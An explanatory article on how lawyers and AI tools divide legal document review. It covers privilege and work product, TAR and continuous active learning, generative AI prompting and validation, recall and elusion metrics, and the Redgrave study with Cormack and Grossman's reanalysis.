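# How Lawyers and AI Share Legal Document Review: Privilege, Case Analysis and Sampling of Unflagged Documents

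## What do lawyers decide when they review documents for a lawsuit?

In a civil lawsuit, each side can usually require the other to hand over documents that bear on the dispute. This stage is called discovery in the United States and disclosure in England. Its central task is document review, which means going through what the client has collected, picking out what the other side may see and holding back what the law protects. Companies do the same work before answering a regulator's demand for documents. People once did all of this reading, but law firms now use software for some of it, including large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT.

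Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD*, which governs disclosure in England's main commercial courts, a "document" is any record containing information. This includes emails, text messages, voicemail, back-ups, "deleted" files and metadata, the hidden data that show, for instance, when someone created a file.

In the United States, a party mostly answers written requests from its opponent, and lawyers call a document responsive if it falls within one of those requests. *Litigation 2026* (Scobie and Edwards, 2026) describes relevance at this stage as typically broader than the test for admitting evidence at trial, so reviewers include many documents that a jury will never see. English commercial courts tie disclosure to a list of disputed issues. A party there must also disclose any unprivileged document it knows is damaging to its own case, even if the court has not ordered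 disclosure.

### One email

In an invented case, a supermarket chain sues a maker of refrigeration units, claiming that the compressors in one model were defective and that the maker knew it. The chain requests all documents about failures of that compressor in 2022 and 2023. The maker's files include a March 2022 email from its chief engineer to its head of production, copied to the company's in-house lawyer. In the first paragraph, the engineer reports that eleven of forty compressors failed a heat test and proposes a new supplier. In the second, the engineer addresses the lawyer by name and asks whether the sales contract obliges the company to warn its customers.

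A reviewer first compares the email with the request. The email is responsive because it concerns the compressor and period that the request covers, and it would still be responsive if it helped the maker. If it had been about the canteen, the reviewer would have set it aside without checking for privilege.

Lawyers next decide whether the email is privileged, meaning the maker may withhold it because it records confidential legal advice or preparation for litigation. The question to the lawyer is a request for legal advice. The paragraph about the heat test is ordinary business between two managers, and copying in a lawyer does not change that.

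The reviewer therefore redacts (blacks out) the second paragraph and leaves the first legible. The party producing the document must also disclose the redaction. EDRM's *Rule 26*, a page from an e-discovery standards group, reprints the main US federal rule on discovery with the drafting committee's note. Under that rule, a party that withholds material as privileged must expressly claim the privilege and describe the material well enough for the other side to assess the claim, without revealing the protected content. Lawyers usually do this in a table called a privilege log.

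Last, the reviewer decides whether the email matters. It suggests that the maker knew of the fault by March 2022, which may be the worst fact for its defence. The reviewer marks it as a key document (many firms say "hot") and tags it to the issue of knowledge. These labels stay with the maker's lawyers, who will use them to build their case or advise the client to settle. The labels don't affect the duty to hand over the email.

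### Privilege and work product

Two separate protections sit behind the word "privileged". The older is attorney-client privilege. A memorandum of the California Law Revision Commission quotes the American Law Institute's finding that every American jurisdiction recognises it in some form. The definition that courts across the country quote comes from a case known as *United Shoe*, and PLI, the Practising Law Institute, sets it out element by element. In plainer words, the privilege applies only if:

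- the person claiming it was a client or was trying to become one;
- the person who received the communication was a lawyer, or a lawyer's subordinate, and was acting as a lawyer at the time;
- the communication relates to a fact that the client told the lawyer, with no strangers present, primarily to obtain a legal opinion, legal services or help in a legal proceeding, and not in order to commit a crime or tort;
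- the client has claimed the privilege and has not waived it.

The engineer's question about the contract is a clear example because the company is the client, the lawyer received the question as its lawyer, and the engineer wanted a legal opinion. The head of production, as a colleague involved in the problem, would not normally count as a stranger. The compressor supplier would, so the company could have lost its protection by copying the supplier in. "Primarily" is hard to apply because in-house lawyers also give commercial advice, often in the same message. The privilege covers what the client told the lawyer but not the underlying fact, so the supermarket can still obtain the laboratory's record of the heat test.

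The second protection is work product. Rule 26(b)(3) ordinarily shields documents and tangible things prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial by a party or its representative, such as a lawyer, consultant, insurer or agent. A document can qualify even if lawyer and client never exchanged it. If the supermarket threatens to sue, and the maker's lawyer hires an outside engineer to take apart some failed compressors and write a memo for the defence, that memo is work product. The factory's monthly failure report is not work product, because the factory would have written it anyway.

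Work product protection is easier to overcome than privilege. The other side can obtain the material by showing that it has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship, as might happen if the engineer's tests had destroyed the last failed compressor. Even then, the court must protect the mental impressions, conclusions, opinions and legal theories of the party's lawyer or other representative. Reviewers check for both protections with particular care because handing over a document can waive them.

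### From collection to production

The email reaches a reviewer partway through a longer process. The company first collects files from the people and systems likely to hold something relevant. Technicians then process the files by converting them into a form that review software can display, removing duplicates and often filtering by date or search term. In first-level review, contract or junior lawyers read and label what remains. More senior lawyers recheck part of that work and decide the difficult questions, especially those about privilege. The team then makes redactions, prepares the log and sends the other side a set of documents, called the production.

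*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes quality control, which catches wrong labels while the review is running, from validation, which tests afterwards whether the whole review worked as it should. It reports that in human review, senior reviewers commonly reread 5% to 15% of each person's documents. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, a company that sells review software, so its praise of such software calls for some caution, though this connection hardly affects its definitions.

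Review is the most expensive part of producing electronic documents. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2012 RAND survey in which it accounted for about 73% of the cost, compared with 19% for processing and 8% for collection. The volume of documents had been growing for decades. In 1972 a federal judge found it mind-boggling that an antitrust case against IBM involved 17 million pages, weighing 87 tons. By 2011 the defendants in litigation over the sweetener aspartame had gathered the equivalent of 80 million pages.

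*AI and the evolution of document review and production* (McQuillen and McCann, 2026) puts human review speed at 40 to 70 documents an hour. At that pace, one person would need between 14,000 and 25,000 hours to read a million documents, or roughly seven to twelve years of full-time work. McQuillen and McCann, who work at the Australian law firm MinterEllison, recall that firms sent the reading to cheaper countries, but this only lowered the hourly cost.

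Public figures on cost are scarce. In one Kansas case that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, handling 322,524 documents from end to end cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. In England, the Disclosure Review Working Group's *Review of Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts* (2026) collected 20 examples in which the cost ran from £4 to £333 per document disclosed. The English figures are higher partly because they divide the total cost by the number of documents disclosed, leaving out those that someone read and set aside. The group also reports that collections now include smartphone data, social media, Teams and Zoom material, and recordings that someone may have to transcribe.

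### How software reaches a label

Keyword search is the simplest method. The lawyers agree on terms, such as "compressor" within ten words of "fail", and the software finds the documents that contain the combination for people to read. Because the search matches only words, it returns an advertisement promising that the compressor will never fail and misses an email that reads "the unit died again". Ahmadia and colleagues recount a well-known 1985 experiment in which experienced lawyers believed their searches had found at least 75% of the responsive documents when they had found about 20%.

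Technology-assisted review, or TAR, predicts labels from lawyers' decisions. In TAR 1.0, the version with a fixed training set, lawyers label a first batch of documents and the software builds a model of the language that goes with each label. The lawyers also label a control set, which the software never trains on. If the model's predictions for the control set differ too much from the lawyers' labels, the lawyers add training documents and test again. They stop when the predictions are good enough and more training no longer helps much. The model then scores the whole collection, and lawyers read only the documents above a chosen score.

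In continuous active learning (CAL, or TAR 2.0), the model trains while reviewers work, without a separate training stage. McQuillen and McCann say reviewers usually start with 500 to 1,000 documents. The model uses their decisions to keep re-ranking the unread documents, putting those most likely to be responsive first. Some teams instead have the software prioritize the documents whose classification is least certain, which can improve the model sooner but means reviewers find the important documents later. Once the ranking settles and responsive documents become rare, the team stops and checks a sample of the unread documents. McQuillen and McCann estimate that CAL often spares reviewers from reading 20% to 40% of the documents. That share shrinks when more than 80% or 90% of the collection is responsive, because reviewers then need to read nearly everything.

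Generative AI review starts from written instructions rather than labelled examples. A lawyer writes a prompt that explains the dispute, the people involved and what counts as responsive. A large language model applies the prompt to each document and returns a label or score, usually with reasons. McQuillen and McCann advise keeping the prompt simple and not stating the client's version of events as fact. To test the prompt, lawyers label a control set of documents without seeing the model's answers, compare their labels with the model's, and rewrite the prompt until the labels agree well enough. The model then reviews the collection, processing thousands of documents in minutes.

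Whether that last method counts as TAR depends on which features one considers. Ahmadia and colleagues treat it as TAR 1.0 with a new classification engine, and it does follow the same sequence of testing, revising and then classifying everything. But as McQuillen and McCann stress, the model does not learn from reviewers' decisions. The name can matter in practice because a court rule or an agreement between the parties may mention only TAR. The Disclosure Review Working Group's list of reforms for the English rules includes clarifying whether the term covers AI.

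### Measuring a review

All four methods miss some responsive documents and pick up some irrelevant ones. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, 100,000 out of a million documents are responsive. The review flags 100,000 documents as responsive and is correct about 55,000 of them.

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 55,000 | 45,000 | 100,000 |
| Unflagged | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
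| Total | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- **Richness** is the share of the whole collection that is responsive: 100,000 of 1,000,000, or 10%.
- **Recall** is the share of all responsive documents that the review found: 55,000 of 100,000, or 55%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged documents that truly are responsive: 55,000 of 100,000, or 55%.
- **Elusion** is the share of unflagged documents that are in fact responsive: 45,000 of 900,000, or 5%.

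Recall and precision are equal here only because the review flagged as many documents as there were responsive ones. Suppose the lawyers lower the tool's threshold so that it flags 200,000 documents, 80,000 of which are responsive. Recall rises to 80%, precision falls to 40%, and elusion falls to 2.5%. The lawyers find 25,000 more responsive documents but have to read 100,000 more documents.

Elusion is the easiest of the four measures to misread. In the table, a review with an elusion of 5% missed 45% of the documents it was looking for, so its recall was 55%, not 95%. Elusion was low because the missed documents were a small share of a very large set of unflagged documents.

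In a real lawsuit nobody knows the true totals, so lawyers estimate these measures from random samples and report a confidence interval with each estimate. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for chance in which documents are sampled. If lawyers drew many samples in the same way and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true figure.

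### How thorough the search must be

American law asks for a reasonable search proportionate to the case, not a perfect one. Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to unprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. It lists six considerations:

- the importance of the issues at stake;
- the amount in controversy;
- the parties' relative access to the information;
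- the parties' resources;
- the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues;
- whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit.

A dispute over the price of a dozen refrigeration units would hardly justify searching every engineer's phone, but it might if the units had held vaccines. The committee's note to the 2015 amendment cautions that money is only one factor, and that a party cannot refuse a request with a stock objection that it is disproportionate. The note says that the party with more information will often carry the heavier burden, "and properly so". It also encourages courts and parties to consider reliable computer searches to reduce the expense.

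In a 2014 case between the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the bank HSBC, a federal judge in New York wrote that "no one could or should expect perfection from this process". The judge did expect good faith and diligence in following the agreed or ordered method. A lawyer must also sign the response to certify that it meets the rules. Rule 26 sets no recall figure. Ahmadia and colleagues reject the common belief that a review is complete at 75% or 80% recall, and would set a different target for a patent case that depends on technical documents than for a routine employment dispute.

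England's practice direction likewise requires disclosure to be reasonable and proportionate, taking into account factors such as the number of documents and the ease and expense of finding them. But in the working group's survey of 215 practitioners, judges and other court users, 67% said that disclosure took a larger share of case costs than it did before the direction's reforms. They most often blamed the procedural work the direction requires, including the document in which the parties negotiate how they will search.

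## Which decisions go to the AI and which to the lawyers?

In an AI-assisted review, lawyers decide what counts as responsive, write the instructions, choose how much error to accept and sign the response. The AI labels the documents. Firms differ mainly in how many of those labels a lawyer checks before production.

The refrigeration maker's case can serve again as an example. All the figures for it are illustrative.

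### The workflow in order

The maker has collected 1.1 million documents. Its lawyers first narrow them by date, search term and custodian (the person whose files they are). WilmerHale's *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology Assisted Review* (2026) advises deciding early whether to apply search terms before TAR, run TAR on a broader collection or blend the two, because that choice affects what TAR can achieve. According to A&O Shearman's *AI In EDiscovery* (2026), filters on dates and names are sometimes more reliable than AI inference. Search terms are cruder, but a term is either in a document or not, so the two sides can negotiate the list of terms. However, a responsive email that contains none of the agreed terms never reaches the AI. The team records each filter and how many documents it removed. In the example, 400,000 remain.

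Next, the lawyers define what counts as responsive, and one of them turns the definition into a prompt. *TAR 1 Reference Model* (Emory, Pickens and Louis, 2024) separates the definition, which should stay fixed throughout the project, from its wording, which the team can keep improving. If the court later extends the supermarket's request to 2021, both the AI's labels and the team's measurements may be wrong.

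Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a prompt as specific as the protocol a firm would give its human reviewers. Omrani and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Bar*, gave GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo this kind of protocol in a live legal matter. Some conditions are better left out of the prompt. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a case study in which generative AI did well on nuanced content but less well on criteria that depended on a date or combined several conditions. The maker's lawyers would therefore leave the 2022–2023 limit to the date filter. They keep every version of the prompt and note why they changed it.

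The team tests the prompt on a random sample that lawyers have labelled, and the lead lawyer decides whether the results are good enough to go on. The team records who labelled the sample, what target it had set beforehand and how the prompt performed. Technicians then run the prompt on all 400,000 documents. They log the date, the prompt version and the model version, and save every label with its reasons, because the same model can give slightly different answers on a second run.

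Software sends each document to a queue based on its label, following rules the lawyers wrote in advance. Here the AI marks 60,000 documents responsive, 15,000 borderline and 325,000 not responsive. Lawyers read the borderline documents. Ahmadia and colleagues also suggest that people read documents with unusual characteristics and those in categories known to be difficult. A scanned drawing with three words on it might qualify.

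Lawyers then check the labels by sampling both groups. The sample of the 60,000 flagged documents shows how often the AI flagged one wrongly, and the sample of the 325,000 unflagged documents helps estimate how many it missed. If the results fall short, the lead lawyer decides whether to revise the prompt, have people read more documents or accept the result as proportionate. Ahmadia and colleagues advise recording failed tests and how the team fixed the problems, because a production that was corrected and retested may be easier to defend than one that nobody tested.

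The team screens documents for privilege before producing them. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) reports that many practitioners still have people do this document by document, because technology-assisted review (TAR) has been less effective at finding privileged documents than responsive ones. The team logs the documents it withholds. A lawyer signs the response, and the team keeps an exact list of what it produced.

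### Sorting by confidence

When a language model labels a document "borderline," that label is not a measured probability. As Emory and colleagues explain, older TAR algorithms calculate a finely graded score for each document, so lawyers can set the cutoff almost anywhere. A language model generates text, which the review software converts into a label or one of a few grades. Even a model told to answer yes or no could produce another word (their example is "giraffe"). The team has to decide how to handle such an answer, and sending the document to a person is safer than treating it as "not responsive."

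A tool that sorts documents into only a few grades can leave lawyers without a suitable cutoff. Emory and colleagues imagine a tool with one cutoff that gives 50% recall and 90% precision, while the next gives 98% recall and 25% precision. A team that wants 80% recall has no cutoff between the two. Emory and colleagues suggest training a conventional ranking algorithm on a modest number of labelled documents and using its scores to order the documents within each grade.

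Sending borderline documents to lawyers also doesn't catch the AI's confident mistakes. If the AI marks a damaging email "not responsive" with high confidence, a lawyer will probably see it only if it turns up in a sample of the unflagged documents.

### What the lawyers read

Suppose a lawyer reads 50 documents an hour, which is within the range that McQuillen and McCann give for human review. Reading all 400,000 would take 8,000 hours. The table compares two ways of reading fewer documents. Its sample sizes are also illustrative.

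| Set | Documents in set | Lawyers read all flagged and borderline documents | Lawyers read all borderline documents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sample, before the run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Marked responsive | 60,000 | 60,000 | 1,000 (sample) |
| Marked borderline | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Marked not responsive | 325,000 | 1,500 (sample) | 1,500 (sample) |
| **Total read** | | **77,500** | **18,500** |
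| **Hours** | | **1,550** | **370** |

Reading all the flagged and borderline documents saves 6,450 hours. Reading only the borderline ones saves 7,630 hours, but lawyers then have to read any unopened documents that the privilege screen picks out. If there are 6,000 of these, reading them takes another 120 hours.

Few firms would read all 400,000 documents today, so 8,000 hours is a high baseline. If CAL spared reviewers 40% of the collection, they would read 240,000 documents in 4,800 hours. In the Kansas litigation over the cost of review, the court awarded costs based on 3,620.9 hours of first- and second-level review for a collection of 322,524 documents. At that rate, 400,000 documents would take about 4,500 hours, close to the CAL estimate. Compared with CAL's 4,800 hours, reading all the flagged and borderline documents saves about 3,250 hours, roughly half the saving in the first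 comparison.

### Filtered and unfiltered review

In a filtered review, a person makes the final decision on every document the tool selects. In an unfiltered review, the tool's label is final, and the selected documents go to the other side unless a separate screen, such as the one for privilege, excludes them. In both, people read only samples of the rest, so filtering doesn't catch documents the tool missed.

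Suppose that 48,000 of the maker's 60,000 flagged documents are responsive. Producing all 60,000 would hand over 12,000 irrelevant documents. Now suppose that lawyers first read all 60,000 and keep 95% of the responsive documents and 10% of the others. They would produce 46,800 documents, about 97% of them responsive, but they would also reject 2,400 responsive documents that the tool had found. Their review would raise precision from 80% to about 97% but lower recall.

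Emory and colleagues at Redgrave Data, a legal technology company, describe the risks of producing documents based on machine labels alone. Any irrelevant documents produced may expose confidential business information, and the other side may object to receiving too much. Privileged or personal material can slip through if it contains none of the screening keywords. The case team also loses the insights that first-level reviewers pass on as they read, so the company's lawyers might not hear about the heat test until the supermarket's lawyers bring it up.

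### Choosing a design

The most cautious design has the AI rank documents while lawyers make the decision on each one, as in CAL. McQuillen and McCann prefer CAL where a court or regulator must approve the method, because courts have long experience with it. It also suits cases where the lawyers are still working out what matters, because the model retrains on their decisions. But the lawyers still read many documents, and they may never reach a responsive one that the model keeps ranking low. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore advise sampling the low-ranked documents both during the review and at the end.

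Lawyers have more reason to accept the AI's labels and check only a sample when the deadline is short, the material is not very sensitive and testing has shown high precision. This approach is easier to justify for documents the other side has produced, because mislabelling them can't give away the client's own secrets, though it can still lead lawyers to miss useful evidence.

A compromise is to keep the AI's clear labels and have lawyers decide the borderline documents. This works if the test sample shows that most of the AI's mistakes are in the borderline group, because the maker's lawyers can then correct them by reading 15,000 documents. If the mistakes are spread evenly across the labels, reading that group corrects only a small part of them.

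Generative AI and CAL can also work together, in either order. A&O Shearman describes using generative AI to find good examples to start training CAL. This can help especially when responsive documents are rare, because a random sample would contain few of them. In an article on Mondaq, the firm describes the reverse order, in which generative AI first selects the documents it predicts are relevant and CAL then ranks them for second-level human review. Lawyers see the important documents sooner and, where the statistics support it, can stop before reviewing them all.

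Lawyers can also divide the collection by source. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that has 90 days to review a million documents. People read 200,000 without AI ranking, CAL handles 300,000 and generative AI classifies 500,000. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing the result with one random sample from the whole million, because courts and opponents judge the production as a whole. They also warn that each added method makes a review harder to explain, and advise using the simplest mix that is adequate.

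Sometimes it is better not to use generative AI. A&O Shearman notes that for a small collection, setting up and testing the tool may cost more than it saves. The firm also urges caution when responsive documents are rare, because the team may need very large samples to test the result. It advises the same caution when the stakes are high or the other side is likely to challenge the review. As part of a challenge, the other side may demand the prompts, which can contain sensitive information.

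### Develop, validate, apply

Ahmadia and colleagues divide the work on a prompt into development, validation and application. During development, lawyers who know the case try the prompt on a small, varied set of documents. They read the AI's labels and reasons, look for responsive documents it missed and irrelevant ones it flagged, and reword the prompt. To validate the prompt, they run it on a random sample from the whole collection and calculate recall, precision and elusion. About 1,000 documents are typically enough if responsive documents are not too rare. If the prompt misses the target, the lawyers go back to developing it. They apply it to the whole collection only after it passes.

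This order saves money because generative AI services may charge for every document they process. A firm that finds a fault in its prompt after the full run may have to pay for a second run. In 2024, Emory and colleagues contrasted this pricing with conventional TAR, which firms could often rerun at no extra cost.

Emory and colleagues say that the person writing the prompt should neither label the control set nor learn what is in it. Suppose the maker's control set contains 150 responsive documents and the prompt finds 120 of them, so recall is 80%. A prompt writer who reads the 30 missed documents might add phrases that catch 12 of them, such as a misspelt part number or a private joke about the compressor. Recall on the control set would rise to 88%, but the prompt may be no better at finding documents in the rest of the collection, which contain different misspellings and jokes. The lawyers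 could then no longer use the 88% to estimate recall for the full run.

A person who both writes the prompt and labels documents may also label doubtful ones in a way that agrees with the prompt. Emory and colleagues recommend that the prompt writer learn from interviews with custodians and from documents outside the control set. They admit that some case teams may find it impractical to give the two jobs to different people.

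A prompt's score can be too high even if its writer never sees the control set. If the team tries ten prompts on the same sample and keeps the best, part of that prompt's lead may be luck. Testing on a fresh sample after the full run corrects for this. Emory and colleagues treat that final test as optional and say it has not been standard practice, while Ahmadia and colleagues recommend it in most cases. The later advice seems better, especially if people have changed some of the AI's labels.

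A test result applies to one prompt, one model and one set of documents. Ahmadia and colleagues say the team may need a new test if it changes the prompt's criteria, the vendor updates the model or the collection changes substantially. If the maker adds files from a factory in Spain, for example, a test on English emails is little evidence of how the prompt will handle them. A model update is the easiest change to miss, because the lawyers haven't changed anything themselves.

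### What firms say they do

A&O Shearman describes combining generative AI with CAL, after which people review the documents the AI selects. The firm says Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR for Review, often works more than 200 times faster than people. It also says it gives Relativity feedback on its products and gets early access to new features, so its assessment is not independent. Chantelle Jalland, an e-discovery specialist at Ashurst Perkins Coie, told Kaplan (2026), in *The value of combining legal knowledge, technology, workflow design and project management*, that the appeal of language models was that they could label documents from a prompt without an initial training round.

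Lawyers from Winston & Strawn were more cautious in LegalTech News' *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026). They expected generative AI to become integral to issue analysis, privilege screening and quality control that year. But they thought people would remain central to deciding which documents to produce, partly because courts had not yet said whether lawyers could rely on AI to make the final decision on whether a document is responsive. A federal court in California has since allowed LinkedIn to narrow its documents with search terms before generative AI review.

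The law firm Redgrave compared the labour in two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the generative AI review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while a team of 24 using CAL took 1,123 hours. The 18 hours can't have included reading every document the AI flagged. An expert's sample suggested that about 3,300 documents were responsive, and the AI found most of them, but a lawyer reading 40 to 70 documents an hour gets through at most 1,260 in 18 hours. The comparison is therefore between people's labels and AI labels that nobody had fully checked, and a firm that reviews the flagged documents before producing them should expect to spend much more than 18 hours.

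Keeling, who co-wrote the study, says in *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's website, that the firm deliberately chose a difficult set of documents. The version that Conventus Law reposted cautions against treating the study as a universal benchmark.

*Am Law 100 Firm Slashed Doc Review Time by Two-Thirds With GenAI*, a case study by the software vendor Everlaw, describes an unnamed large US firm producing documents to the government. After refining its criteria, the firm labelled 126,000 documents in about a day. It reportedly needed a quarter of the staff and less than half the time of a comparable conventional review. The case study is marketing, and because the firm is anonymous, outsiders can't check whether the two reviews were comparable.

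Figures on adoption are even weaker. *Why AI document review works best with humans side by side*, published by EY, cites a 2025 survey in which 63% of legal departments planned to use more technology to control costs. In a separate poll by EY, which sells help with such reviews, 89% of corporate legal and compliance decision-makers reported some hesitation about AI tools, for reasons including legal risk, doubts about quality and fear of losing control. Neither figure shows how many reviews use AI or how many firms accept its labels unchanged.

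### Do reviewers defer to the AI's reasons?

Filtered review depends on reviewers' willingness to disagree with the tool. If they accept whatever it suggests, the client pays for 1,500 hours of reading and gets much the same production as in an unfiltered review. Generative AI may make this more likely because it gives a fluent explanation for each label, often quoting the document. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its label and may lead reviewers to rely too much on the model. Emory and colleagues point out that an explanation is itself predicted text, so it doesn't make the label more credible.

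In the Redgrave study, a single expert labelled a sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's output. The researchers then showed him the AI's reasons and citations for documents he had marked not responsive. Cameron reports that, out of 151 close calls, the expert changed ten to responsive and six to borderline. The researchers treated the ten as responsive documents he had missed. Cameron objects that the AI's reasons may simply have persuaded him, since no second expert judged whether the changes were correct. Nobody tested whether the AI's reasons could also persuade him to change his responsive labels.

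The expert left 135 of the 151 unchanged, so he did not accept everything. But he was a specialist who had already given his own answer. A contract reviewer who sees the AI's reasons before forming a view, and has about a minute for each document, may be more easily swayed by them.

Cameron proposes an experiment that would use the AI's reasons to challenge both "responsive" and "not responsive" labels. An independent expert would judge whether each change was a correction or only the result of persuasion. He says nobody has run it yet. Until someone does, the size of the effect in legal review is unknown.

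Firms can still take precautions. For test samples, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers first label the documents without seeing the AI's answers, then examine the disagreements and log every label they change. Doing this for all 75,000 flagged and borderline documents in the maker's case would lose much of the time the AI saves, but a firm could do it for a few hundred. It could also add some documents with deliberately wrong AI labels and count how many the reviewers correct. A&O Shearman notes that aiR for Review can give counterpoints to its own labels, which may help, though the reviewer is still reading the AI's account of the document.

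## How accurate are AI tools and human reviewers at finding relevant documents?

Whether a reviewer should defer to the AI depends partly on which of them is right more often. In two published comparisons, both written by people who make or use the tools, generative AI found many more of the responsive documents than first-level reviewers did, but also flagged more irrelevant ones. Two academics have since reanalysed the better-known comparison and concluded that the AI did no better than older methods.

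### How human review stopped being the standard

Lawyers long treated a person reading every document as the standard for judging any shortcut. Three studies weakened that assumption.

The 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, described earlier, showed how badly lawyers can misjudge what they have missed. But they tested keyword searches, so their result doesn't show that reading every document works badly.

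In 2010, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot compared how the original reviewers, two new teams and software labeled documents from a "second request", a demand for more information that the US Department of Justice makes when it investigates a merger. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, report that of all the documents that either the original reviewers or a new team marked responsive, both had marked only about one in six. With so little agreement, at least one of the reviews must have been a poor standard for judging the software.

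In 2011 Grossman and Cormack argued that technology-assisted review (TAR) can be more effective than exhaustive manual review and take less effort. They drew on the 2009 round of TREC, a series of search-technology tests, which used 569,034 emails. Only 0.3% to 1.5% of the emails were responsive to each request, yet the TAR results ranged from 86.5% recall with 67.3% precision to 69.2% recall with 88.4% precision. The results came from particular teams using particular methods, so they don't mean that every TAR product will beat every group of reviewers.

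### The Redgrave study

In June 2026, Redgrave published a comparison of two reviews of the same opioid documents. The task was harder than finding documents on a topic. Keeling explains that a document was responsive only if it contained evidence of compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal requirements on drug marketing and controlled substances, so a sales plan that merely mentioned an opioid did not count.

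In one review, a lawyer wrote prompts and Relativity's aiR for Review labelled every document. In the other, contract reviewers read documents in the order that Relativity's active learning tool suggested. The review company that supplied them describes its part in Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). The reviewers did not know they were taking part in a study, so they had no reason to work with unusual care. They read 34,409 documents that the tool had selected and later the remaining 10,595, so every document has a human label.

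The expert marked 73 of the 1,000 randomly sampled documents as responsive. The table treats his labels as correct and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Generative AI | Contract team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Elusion | about 1% | about 3% |

These percentages mean that the AI flagged 224 of the 1,000 documents, 64 of which were responsive, while the contract team flagged 120, 47 of which were responsive. The AI therefore found 17 more responsive documents but also flagged 87 more irrelevant ones. Across the whole collection, it would have flagged about 10,000 documents, about 7,200 of them irrelevant.

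The intervals for recall don't overlap, so luck in drawing the sample is unlikely to explain the gap. They are wide because the recall figures are based on only 73 documents. Cameron adds that the contract team's quality check had put its recall at 100%, because the check relied on the team's own labels. He also notes that the researchers attribute the 64% to this team and set-up, not to active learning in general, so he thinks the title of their article for lawyers, *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*, slightly overstates the result.

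Several of those involved had a commercial interest. Redgrave advises clients on e-discovery, and Cimplifi, which calls itself a neutral participant, sells review services that use AI. Relativity makes both of the tools in the study and distributes the paper through its web page *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, where it calls the study independent and advertises a 98% reduction in review hours. However, Keeling recalls in Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field* that he was "very skeptical" that generative AI could identify relevant documents better than existing tools. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) also set out, in *Humans Against the Machines*, to reaffirm "the superiority of human attorneys" in document review.

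### Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis

Redgrave gave its data to Cormack and Grossman of the University of Waterloo, who object that the headline figures compare two different tasks. In the managed review, a document counted as found only if the active learning tool selected it and a contract reviewer then marked it responsive. In the AI review, the AI tool's label was enough.

Cormack and Grossman calculated the recall of each tool both ways, again treating the expert's labels as correct.

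| Who has the final say | Generative AI | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| The tool (unfiltered) | 88% | 97.2% |
| The contract team (filtered) | 59.5% | 64% |

Redgrave's headline compares the 88% in the upper row with the 64% in the lower row. Within each row, active learning has the higher recall.

The contract team rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no tool could achieve recall above about 66% in a filtered review, where the team had the final say. This is why the AI's recall fell from 88% to 59.5% when the team checked its selections.

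But the table leaves out how many documents each tool selected, which makes active learning look better than it was. Active learning selected 34,409 documents, about 76% of the collection. Producing them all would have handed over nearly every responsive document, but only about 9% of the production would have been responsive, compared with 28.6% for the AI. Cormack and Grossman accept that an unfiltered review of this kind would probably be disproportionate. In the filtered comparison, the contract team would have had to read only the 10,000 or so documents that the AI flagged, less than a third of what it read with active learning, but recall would have been about five points lower.

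Cormack and Grossman also compare the tools at equal volumes, using gain curves that plot the number of responsive documents found against the number selected. They acknowledge that the AI does better than Relativity's active learning at some points on the curve, but say the differences are within the sampling error. With only 73 responsive documents in the sample, that error is so large that the comparison could miss a useful advantage for either tool. The reanalysis removes most of the evidence that generative AI is much better, but it can't establish that the tools are equally good.

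Their second objection is that the contract reviewers, the lawyer who wrote the prompt and the expert may each have understood the responsiveness test differently. If the prompt writer's understanding happened to be closer to the expert's than the reviewers' was, the AI would score higher even if its technology were no better. Redgrave has kept the prompts confidential, so outsiders can't judge how likely this is.

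### An older method trained on 2,000 labels

Cormack and Grossman then ran two older learning methods on the same documents. With ordinary continuous active learning (CAL) and the contract team making the final decisions, they reached the same recall as Relativity's active learning after reading fewer documents. For unfiltered review, they used scalable CAL (S-CAL), which needs a fixed number of labels. They trained it on the contract team's labels for 2,000 documents, none of them from the expert's sample.

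S-CAL roughly matched generative AI at both of the AI's usable cutoffs. The stricter cutoff counts only documents that the AI firmly labelled "responsive". The looser one, which gives the 88% recall, also counts documents that the AI labelled marginal or failed to process. S-CAL gives lawyers a wider choice of cutoffs because it estimates how recall and precision change along the whole ranking. It could also reach 100% recall, which the AI never did, but lawyers would have to accept many more irrelevant documents.

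Cormack and Grossman describe S-CAL as cheap and fast. After less than an hour of preparation, it took eight seconds to train and run on ordinary hardware. Producing the 2,000 labels takes much longer: at 40 to 70 documents an hour, a team would need 29 to 50 hours. Redgrave reported that the AI took 18 hours of a lawyer's time. A contract reviewer's hour costs less than a lawyer's, and the AI also has processing costs. Relativity would not tell Cormack and Grossman how much processing a subscription includes or what it charges beyond that, so they could not compare the total costs.

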